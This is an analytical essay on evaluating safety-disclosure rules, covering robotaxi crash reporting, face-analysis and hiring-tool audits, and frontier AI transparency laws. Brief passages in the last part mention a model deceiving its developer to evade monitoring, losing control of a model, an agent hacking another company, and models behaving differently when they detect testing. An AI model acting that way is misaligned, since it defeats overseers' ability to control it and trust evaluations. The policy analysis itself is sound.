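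After states restructured their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of all commercial reactors to independent companies. Because only some reactors were sold, the effect of the sales was easier to identify. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety, while others expected better management. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) applied a difference-in-differences design to various measures of safety and found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors generated more electricity. In an article for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman (2014) says only that safety did not get worse and may have improved. She argues that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding incidents. One likely reason is that a reactor has no electricity to sell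 while it is shut down.

An invented example shows why the same design can't tell us about INPO:

| Reactors | Incidents before the sales | Incidents after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Not sold | 10 | 7 | −3 |

If the parallel-trends assumption holds, the sales prevented one incident per reactor. INPO reviewed both groups of reactors throughout. Its reviews may have caused all of the fall of three among the unsold reactors, or none of it, and the difference between the groups would still be −1. The design gives a credible estimate of the effect of ownership because it removes the effects of whatever the two groups share, including INPO's reviews.

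Even for ownership, the parallel trends assumption may not hold, since buyers may have chosen plants that were about to improve anyway. But with two groups, researchers can at least compare trends from before the sales.

### What counts as a self-driving crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. Its order distinguishes automated driving systems, which are designed to do all of the driving under certain conditions, from driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. These are the current rules, as described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026):

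| Crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | within five days | within five days |
| None of the above, but a vehicle needs towing | within five days | no report |
| Less severe, with damage above $1,000 | monthly | no report |
| Damage up to $1,000, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | monthly | no report |
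| Damage up to $1,000, and another vehicle hit the automated car | no report | no report |

The last row dates from an amendment that took effect in June 2025. Before then, companies also had to report minor bumps. The amendment probably affected the reporting of many crashes, because other drivers often run into automated cars from behind. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022, according to a study cited in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). If reports fell after June 2025, part of the fall would come from the amendment.

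The probability of detecting a crash also varies between companies. A robotaxi company owns its cars and receives data from their many sensors. The maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may not learn of a crash until the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that a manufacturer with advanced data transmission may report more crashes than one without it. If two manufacturers each have 100 crashes, but one learns of 90 and the other of 30, the second will look three times as safe.

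In May 2026, NHTSA proposed keeping the order in its current form for another three years, and it is planning a permanent regulation. It rejected requests to collect data on near misses and total mileage, and to require independent verification. The agency calls the order an early-warning system for defects and says it is not designed for comparing companies. That defence is reasonable for a regulator's tool, since regulators can ask for the mileage during an investigation, but the missing mileage is a serious problem for anyone trying to measure whether cars have become safer.

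### Crashes per mile

Recorded crashes depend on distance as well as safety:

recorded crashes = miles driven × true crashes per mile × detection probability

Companies reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before the California State Assembly published its paper in June 2026, a large share of all crashes reported since 2021. We can't say whether the cars became more dangerous without knowing how many miles they drove.

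Only Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, combined this mileage with federal crash reports for 2021–2024 to compare the cars with human drivers. Because human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, the study counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22% of 736. Counting all 736 would have made the cars' crash rate look more than four times as high.

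Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. This was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places. The researchers had to judge which crashes to count, but at the human rate Waymo would have had about 200 (64 / 0.32), so they would have to have missed about two-thirds of its comparable crashes for the two rates to be equal. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though this was based on little data.

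This is fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. It doesn't show whether the reporting rule made the cars safer, because the company was subject to the rule for nearly the whole period.

### California's disengagement reports

California used another measure for cars in testing. Companies had to report each year how many miles their cars drove autonomously and how often they *disengaged*, meaning that the technology failed or somebody had to turn it off for safety. Journalists and campaigners divided the miles by the number of disengagements. In the reports for 2020, Waymo averaged 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise averaged 28,520 (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*). Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, criticised the robotics company Nuro because its average fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025 (157,561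 miles / 244 disengagements).

Nuro's software may have got worse, but the company could also have moved its tests to harder roads or told its drivers to take over sooner. Whether safety "requires" a driver to intervene is partly a matter of opinion. A company could improve its average by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make its tests more dangerous. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the leading companies were by then questioning the value of the data.

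The reports also left out most of the driving because they covered only cars with a testing permit, which drove about 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo also had a permit for commercial service, and the California State Assembly puts its total at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025. When a company moved its best cars from testing into service, they dropped out of the disengagement figures, and the average for the remaining test cars could fall even though no car had changed.

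In April 2026 California stopped requiring disengagement reports. The Department of Motor Vehicles' *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that the department agreed with complaints about overreporting of routine events with no bearing on safety. Companies must instead report total miles, system failures in which a test driver had to take over, and driverless cars that get stuck in traffic and need a human to move them. For cars in testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

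Sensors can measure braking, so the new definition leaves less to the company's judgement than the old one did. But researchers can't compare disengagements before April 2026 with system failures after it. A car that brakes hard to avoid a child will also add to the count, so fewer events would not always mean safer driving.

### Did crash reporting prevent crashes?

The federal order has led regulators to act. NHTSA says that reports on driver assistance have informed numerous investigations, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) writes that the agency used the data to encourage several voluntary recalls of automated driving systems. We don't know how many crashes these investigations and recalls prevented.

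Individual cases can't show whether incident reporting reduces failures. In October 2021 a test car belonging to the company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California, less than 2.5 seconds after a rounding error had switched off its automated driving system. After the company reported the crash, the DMV withdrew its permit, and a federal investigation ended in a recall of three vehicles. But Pony.ai corrected the code immediately after the crash, and it had good reasons to do that without any reporting rule.

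The problem at Cruise was the company's own account of a crash. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023, the DMV withdrew its permit over claims that Cruise had paused the video before the dragging began. Cruise later gave up its robotaxi service, which ended crashes by its robotaxis, but it is hard to credit the reporting rule because the accident was serious enough to attract attention anyway. NHTSA argues that verifying each company's account would delay the reports, and it checks police reports, news stories and complaints instead.

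None of the studies or figures above isolates an effect of reporting on crashes, and the federal order makes one hard to isolate. The order applied at about the same time to all the named companies, which included the main developers of automated driving. According to NHTSA, timely crash notifications before the order were limited and inconsistent across manufacturers, so there is no reliable earlier count for comparison. A study that used the few earlier reports would probably find a sharp rise in crashes after 2021, for the same reason that recorded failures rose from 30 to 40 in the invented industry.

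The 2026 changes will be no easier to evaluate. When California replaced its disengagement reports, it also began to require a structured safety case and a minimum number of test miles, and it gave the DMV new powers to limit a company's fleet or hours. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July NHTSA allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. If crashes per mile fall in California over the next few years, the new reporting will be only one of several possible reasons.

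## What audits and disclosures have changed in AI so far

Many AI failures leave no evidence that an outsider could count, unlike a robotaxi crash, which leaves a damaged car and often a police report. A face-analysis program may mislabel a photograph, or a hiring tool may rank a good applicant too low, and she never learns why she got no interview. Somebody has to test the system to find such errors.

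Researchers have studied two attempts to make companies act on audit results. In one, academics tested face-analysis products, and the press named the companies that sold them. In the other, New York City required employers to publish audits of their hiring software. Outsiders had verified the face-analysis results before companies received them, so that case tests whether companies respond. The New York law tests the earlier steps, disclosure and verification, where most of its problems arose.

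### Three named companies and two others

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that predict a person's gender from a photograph. At the time, only about 5% of the faces in some widely used test sets were darker-skinned, so a product could misclassify most of those faces and still score well. For their study, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set, in which 45% of the people were women and 46% had darker skin. All three products made the most errors on darker-skinned women, with error rates as high as 35%.

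Buolamwini and Gebru sent IBM, Microsoft and Megvii a version of their paper that didn't name the companies on 19 December 2017. The New York Times named them on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Megvii released theirs after about 190 days.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* and added two companies that Gender Shades had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The "gap" in this table is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, in percentage points.

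| Product | Named in 2018? | All errors, 2017 | All errors, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | no | unknown | 6.6% | unknown | 22.5 |
| Amazon | no | unknown | 8.7% | unknown | 31.4 |

The named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, for whom their error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's product misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women but made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

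IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Together with the timing, this makes it likely that the audit had some influence. It isn't proof, because a company might present an update it had already planned as a response to criticism.

### What five companies can show

Nobody tested Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so one of the four numbers that a difference-in-differences design needs is missing. We can still calculate what it would have to be if the audit had no effect. The average gap at the named companies fell from about 30 points to 7, a drop of 22 before rounding. Amazon and Kairos had an average gap of 27 points in 2018, so to have improved as much, they would have needed a gap of about 49 points in 2017. Both products would then have been hardly better than guessing at random, which would misclassify half of all darker-skinned women.

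If the gap at the other two companies was 35 points in 2017, about the same as at IBM and Face++, it would have narrowed by 8 points, and the estimated effect would be (−22) − (−8) = −14 points. So the named companies very probably improved more than the other two.

It is harder to show that the audit caused the improvement. The three named companies had the three smallest gaps in 2018. If someone had chosen the names at random and naming had no effect, this would still happen one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three companies out of five. That is the strongest result this test can give with five companies, however large the improvement.

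Buolamwini and Gebru picked companies partly for their market share. The second test added Amazon after news that police were using its product, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed Gender Shades. Because the companies weren't chosen at random, the named ones may have had better plans for an update before anyone tested them, which could make the comparison overstate the audit's effect. But if Kairos improved its product because of an audit that didn't name it, the comparison understates the effect.

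The dates also don't show whether public naming was necessary. IBM's new version came only two weeks after the New York Times article, so IBM had probably started work while its results were still private. But a company that gets a private warning behaves differently if it expects publication. The audit combined private warnings with public naming, and neither Amazon nor Kairos received only one of them.

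### Test errors and harm

The re-audit measured errors on one set of photographs, not harm. The named companies did not have those photographs, but they could have used the published paper to build a similar set and tuned their products to it.

IBM reported that its new program had an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the re-audit found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which the program was more than 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer. Both figures may be correct, but a customer who saw only IBM's would have thought errors were about a fifth as common as the auditors found.

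Progress on guessing gender is also weak evidence of progress in other uses of face analysis. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. These errors can cause harm more directly than errors in guessing gender, since a false match can let a stranger through a passport gate.

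Some repairs created new problems. To make its training data more diverse, IBM compiled a large set of faces from photographs on Flickr. The people who had uploaded them could not have agreed to this use.

A much bigger change came in June 2020, during the protests over racial injustice in the United States. IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until Congress regulated the technology. Gender Shades contributed to these decisions. Shareholders had cited it when they asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters to federal agencies. But the protests explain the timing better than an audit from two years earlier. Withdrawing a product from police use ends its errors in police work, though total errors could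 still rise if police switch to a worse product from another company.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City tried to make audits routine instead of relying on researchers to start them, as two academics did with Gender Shades. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only after a bias audit and only if it gives the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must audit the tool every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website.

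The audit compares groups by race and sex, using the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%), the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 21/30 = 0.7. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

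Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could comply by publishing that number, although it might still be liable under older laws against discrimination. The city expected publicity to discourage biased tools, because applicants could avoid employers that used them and employers would have a reason to demand fairer ones from vendors.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

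For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched employers' websites as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They checked 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

It doesn't follow that the other 95% broke the law. An employer with no visible audit or notice may be in any of these situations:

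- It does not use an automated hiring tool.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It sends its notices to applicants by email or post.
- It has posted the documents where hardly anyone will find them.

The law gives employers a lot of room to decide that it doesn't cover them. It applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of these said the law did not apply to them.

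The compliance rate we want is

compliance rate = covered employers with a posted audit / all covered employers

but outsiders don't know the denominator. If the law covered all 267 employers with jobs in the city, the rate was 5%. If it covered only the 14 that posted an audit, the rate was 100%. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Searching more websites would not narrow the range, because a website doesn't show how much weight recruiters give to a score. Even the numerator is uncertain, since one employer posted an audit together with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered.

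### Why the published results looked good

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Most hiring tools in New York may treat groups about equally, but auditors told the researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, if not most, violate the rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search.

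Employers have good reason to be selective about which audits they post. A plaintiff or a federal regulator could use a bad audit as evidence of discrimination, whereas the city's fine for not posting one is at most $1,500 per violation per day. The same incentive may lead AI developers to ignore California's training-data law.

Selective publication can make tools look better than they are. Suppose 400 employers each use a covered tool, and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 20 of the 200 employers with good results publish their audits, but only one of the 200 with bad results does, readers will see 21 audits, of which 20 (95%) look fine.

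Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, continued the search until November 2024. They found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. They also found problems in the ratios themselves, the most serious of which is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. Here is an invented example:

| Applicants | Number | Selected |
|---|---|---|
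| Men | 100 | 50 |
| Women | 100 | 45 |
| Sex unknown | 100 | 40 |

If the auditor ignores the last row, the impact ratio for women is 45/50 = 0.9. But if the 40 successful applicants in that row were all men and the 60 unsuccessful ones all women, the tool selected 90 of 140 men (64%) and 45 of 160 women (28%), a ratio of 0.44. In the opposite case, it selected women at almost twice the rate of men. The true ratio is probably much nearer to 0.9 than to either extreme, but the audit cannot rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found that in the real audits, too, missing data could often determine whether a tool met the rule. The two extremes are the same kind of bounds as those on unrecorded failures in the discussion of incident reporting.

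An auditor could also follow the city's rules exactly and miss a disparity in tools that score applicants. For these tools, the law defines the rate as the share of a group that scores above the median. An employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants might interview only the ten with the highest scores. If 50 men and 50 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if eight of the top ten are men, men are four times as likely as women to get an interview.

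Employers often replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. The city keeps no public register of audits, so researchers can follow a tool from year to year only if somebody happened to save the earlier audits.

### One problem found, or seventeen

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work over the law's first two years and called its enforcement "ineffective". A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the department found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

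The city's count of problems was low because the department checked the posted audits poorly. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. Anyone who relied on the count would have concluded that the audits were nearly always in order.

The department also depended on complaints from the public. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. A better hotline would help only a little, since applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. An employer that breaks the law by not giving notice hides the violation from the people most likely to report it.

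The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Where appropriate, it will interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools, which could show whether the law covers those tools. If it does this well, recorded violations should rise sharply because it will detect more of them.

### Three gaps in one law

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in policies on AI training data. The facts developers must disclose may not serve the policy's goal, the requirement may go unenforced, and the disclosures may not change what developers do. Local Law 144, which concerns hiring rather than training data, has all three gaps.

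The law aims to reduce discrimination, but its audits leave out disability and age, and they can miss unequal treatment by race or sex for the reasons above. Stricter enforcement could not fix this, because it could only make more employers publish a ratio that doesn't measure what applicants need to know.

The Comptroller found that enforcement was also weak. Employers choose and pay their own auditors, as plants in Gujarat did. The law forbids auditors to have a financial stake in the outcome, but it doesn't assign them at random or require anyone to recheck their numbers.

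Even accurate and complete audits might not have changed much. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 distinct audit reports they found explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Employers generally don't have to offer another form of assessment, so an applicant who objects to a tool may have to give up the job, and other employers may be no better. Shen and colleagues point out a similar problem for people who object to a developer's use of copyrighted data, since every good model may have been trained that way.

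Shen and colleagues recommend a standard format and a single website for disclosures, along with policies to help journalists, academics and non-profits analyse them. A central register would have saved Gerchick and colleagues hundreds of hours and preserved the old audits, but it would not have revealed tools that employers chose not to declare.

Stricter disclosure rules can also backfire. Shen and colleagues give the example of food companies, which reported sesame as an ingredient more often after American law made them declare it as an allergen, because over-reporting it was less risky than leaving it out. If New York raised its fines, some employers might post audits for all their software, which would make the important audits harder to find.

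### Employers that avoided the tools

Few employers published audits. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers instead avoided automated tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. One company that replied to Wright and colleagues said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The law seems to have changed employers' behaviour without the public reading anything, just as chemical companies cut pollution before anyone had read their reports.

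We can't tell whether replacing these tools with human recruiters reduced discrimination. Suppose a tool selects women at 85% of the rate at which it selects men, and the law leads an employer to replace it with recruiters. Women who apply are better off if the recruiters' figure is 95%, but worse off if it is 75%. No law requires employers to publish these figures for human recruiters, so we can't make the comparison for the employers that stopped using a tool.

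Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Even if every employer complied, the posted audits could not show the law's effect, because there are no audits from before the law for comparison. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) has since called for a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. If the study covers only people who already have jobs, it will miss the applicants whom a tool rejected.

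### Scoring developers on openness

Local Law 144 concerns employers, most of which rent their hiring tools from other companies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) instead covers the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie chatbots and many other products. Its first edition scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they made public, such as whether they disclosed the size of their model. The average score was 37. Meta scored highest, with 54, and Amazon scored lowest, with 12.

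The index measures how much developers publicly disclose about their models, data and policies, not how safe their models are. A developer could score highly by describing a dangerous model in detail. Shen and colleagues, including Bommasani, observe that it is unclear what improvement each of the index's questions about data is meant to bring about.

Whether a developer is open or closed would also confound any correlation between these scores and failures. Three of the four highest-scoring developers were open, meaning that they released their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for others to download. On questions about data, labour and computing power, open developers averaged 53% and closed ones 9%. Comparing high and low scorers would therefore largely mean comparing open and closed developers, which differ in other ways that affect failures. For example, a closed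 developer can withdraw a faulty model from all its users, but an open one can't recall downloaded copies.

The index could still help show whether ranking developers makes them more open. All ten developers responded to their draft scores, and eight contested some of them, so they evidently cared about the result. Of the 100 indicators, 82 were already satisfied by at least one developer, which suggests that the others could disclose much more if they wanted to. If a developer's score rose after the index was published, the ranking might have made the developer more open, but the developer could also have picked the easiest points or had other reasons to publish.

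The ten developers disclosed least about what happens after release. They scored an average of 11% on questions about their models' impact. None had published an outside assessment of whether its safety measures worked, and none reported how much people used its model or in which industries. Researchers comparing failures at these developers would therefore have lacked the number of uses, much as the federal crash reports lack the miles that self-driving cars have driven.

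## Studies that could measure the effect of AI transparency laws

The ten developers in the transparency index chose what to publish. Several laws now require the largest developers to publish some information. This should help researchers, because a developer that is required to publish may not care more about safety than one that isn't. But the laws cover nearly all the developers of the most capable models, so there are few others to compare them with.

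### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its developer counts as *large* if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

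Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same thresholds, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Only Illinois requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

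| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Independent audit of large developers | no | no | yearly from 2028 |

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess the model's risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

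Congress could still change the American rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand, but the full text of that version had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As of early December, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law.

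### Comparing states, developers or years

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia calling the states "laboratories of democracy". Fiefia's AI transparency bill died in the Utah Senate in 2026, so Utah might seem a natural comparison group for California.

But people in Utah and California use the same chatbots. Suppose SB 53 leads a developer to repair a fault, and failures fall from 10 to 8 per million uses in both states. The difference-in-differences estimate is (8 − 10) − (8 − 10) = 0, although the law prevented a fifth of all failures. This is the most extreme form of interference, because the comparison group receives the whole benefit.

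The different starting dates don't help either. New York's law covers any model that operates even partly in New York, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California. The states are therefore adding duties to the same companies one after another, which leaves no group of not-yet-regulated developers to compare them with.

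The revenue cutoff looks more promising. Frontier developers on both sides of the $500 million cutoff have to report incidents, but only those above it need a published risk plan and, in Illinois, an audit. A regression discontinuity design, which would compare developers just above and just below the cutoff, could in principle isolate the effect of these extra duties. But only twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, so at most a few can have revenue near $500 million. A fast-growing developer may also go from well below the cutoff to well above it within a year.

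Developers can also stay below the computing threshold by ending a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations. Counting fine-tuning and affiliates' revenue closes two other loopholes but doesn't prevent this. Developers above and below the threshold might then not be comparable. The cutoffs may also change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them.

In Europe, researchers could compare models released just before the new rules took effect in August 2025 with those released just after. But developers choose their release dates, and one that expected trouble with the rules had a reason to release its model earlier.

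The remaining option is to compare the same developers before and after a law. Here is an invented example:

| | Tasks given to AI | Serious failures | Failures per billion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the law | 1 billion | 100 | 100 |
| Two years later | 3 billion | 180 | 60 |

Failures rose by 80%, while the failure rate fell by 40%. Neither number measures the effect of the law. Newer models may make fewer mistakes on the old tasks, which would make the law look more effective than it is. People may also trust these models with harder and more dangerous tasks, which would make the law look useless. We don't know in which direction the comparison is biased, so we can't correct for it.

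### What to count

The best-known public records of AI failures are voluntary databases, such as the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors check it against public news reports. Failures that journalists don't cover are therefore likely to be missing. A transparency law can also make failures more likely to be detected by giving journalists more to write about.

Researchers also need to know which developer's model failed, because otherwise they can't assign the failure to the treated group or the comparison group. Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Data Transparency*, took from the database 135 recent incidents that mentioned data. After removing duplicates, incidents that named no system and other unsuitable cases, they had 54 systems, and they could not identify the underlying model for 29 of them.

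Mandatory reports should be better at this, because the developer knows which model failed. But the three state laws define a critical safety incident very narrowly:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

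A catastrophic risk here means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers and does $20 million of damage but injures nobody, its developer need not report this unless the agent also deceived the developer in the way the last item describes. There may therefore be almost no reports in most years, regardless of what the laws achieve.

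Outside researchers won't see individual reports, because all three states exempt them from public records requests. The yearly summaries will contain anonymised totals, so nobody can use them to compare developers.

Near misses are more common than serious harm, but somebody has to notice them and be willing to report them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems both help people learn from mistakes and hold companies accountable. An evaluator mainly needs candid reports, so she should probably collect them through a body that can't punish anyone, just as NASA collects safety reports from pilots.

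Researchers also need an estimate of how many events go unreported. In a longer version of the article, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and birds or other wildlife reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. For AI, researchers would need such an estimate from both before and after a law, since the law may change the share of events that are reported.

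Fixed tests avoid the reporting problem. An outside organisation gives every new model the same tasks, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack or staying within the permissions a user has granted, and counts failures the same way each time. If the organisation keeps the tasks secret, developers can't easily tune their models to them. But a test misses whatever its designers did not think of, and a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. A test also stops being informative once every model passes it. Fixed tests are better for comparing models over time than for estimating how much harm those models do.

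### The right measure of use

All these counts, except those from fixed tests, depend on how much people use AI, so they should be divided by the number of times the failure could have happened. For a hiring tool, that is the number of applicants it screens. For an AI agent, it might be the number of tasks it attempts. The number of users is a poor substitute, because one user may ask for a recipe while another lets an agent run a company's servers all night.

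Tasks also differ in difficulty. If an agent fails on 1% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, and the share of hard tasks rises from 10% to 50%, its overall failure rate rises from 1.4% to 3% even if the agent stays the same. Evaluators should therefore compare rates within each kind of task, or use the standardisation described earlier.

None of the three state laws requires developers to publish how much people use their models. The transparency reports cover details such as release dates, supported languages and intended uses. New York could require usage data without a new statute, since its law lets the responsible office consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Asking large developers how many tasks of each kind their models perform would help researchers more than asking for longer reports.

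### How many failures a study needs

If two groups have the same amount of use and failures occur independently at a steady rate, the number of failures in each group follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

Let μ be the expected number of failures in the comparison group and r the fraction that would remain under the intervention, so that r = 0.8 for a 20% cut. The expected difference between the groups is μ − rμ, and its standard error is √(μ + rμ). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the two-sided 5% level, the difference has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

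μ − rμ = 2.8 × √(μ + rμ)

Solving for μ gives

μ = 7.85 × (1 + r) / (1 − r)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding.

| True reduction in failures | Expected failures needed in the comparison group |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,490 |
| 20% | about 350 |
| 30% | about 150 |
| 50% | about 50 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires roughly four times as many failures. To detect a modest benefit, a study therefore has to look at a very common kind of failure or cover an enormous amount of use.

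Suppose twelve developers each have ten serious failures a year, and a law covers six of the developers. The other six are the comparison group, with 60 failures a year. At that rate, a study would need almost six years to detect a 20% cut in failures among the covered developers, and by then the developers would have replaced their models many times.

Even this estimate is too optimistic, because AI failures are often not independent. One faulty update can cause hundreds of failures in a day. If the variance in failure counts is five times the average, the study needs five times as many failures, or about 1,750 to detect a 20% cut. Six developers per group are also very few when one bad update can account for most of the total.

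### Catastrophes and near misses

The same formula shows why nobody can measure the effect of transparency on catastrophes this way. Suppose that without a rule there would be one AI catastrophe every ten years. To detect a rule that prevents half of them, researchers would need about 50 catastrophes in a comparison group, which would take about 500 years.

We also learn little from a record with no catastrophes. If they occur independently at an average of 0.3 a year, the chance of seeing none in ten years is e^(−3), or about 5%. So after ten years without a catastrophe, we could not confidently rule out a rate of almost one every three years, whether or not the rule was in force.

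Researchers might count near misses instead, but a fall in near misses is useful evidence only if catastrophes become less likely as a result. Here is an invented case in which they hardly do:

| Kind of near miss | Number per year | Chance that each becomes a catastrophe | Expected catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 990 | 1 in a million | 0.00099 |
| Dangerous | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |

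Suppose a reporting rule halves the number of minor near misses but doesn't change the number of dangerous ones. Total near misses fall from 1,000 to 505, almost 50%, but expected catastrophes fall by only 4.5%. An evaluator who looked only at the total would overstate the rule's benefit by a factor of about eleven.

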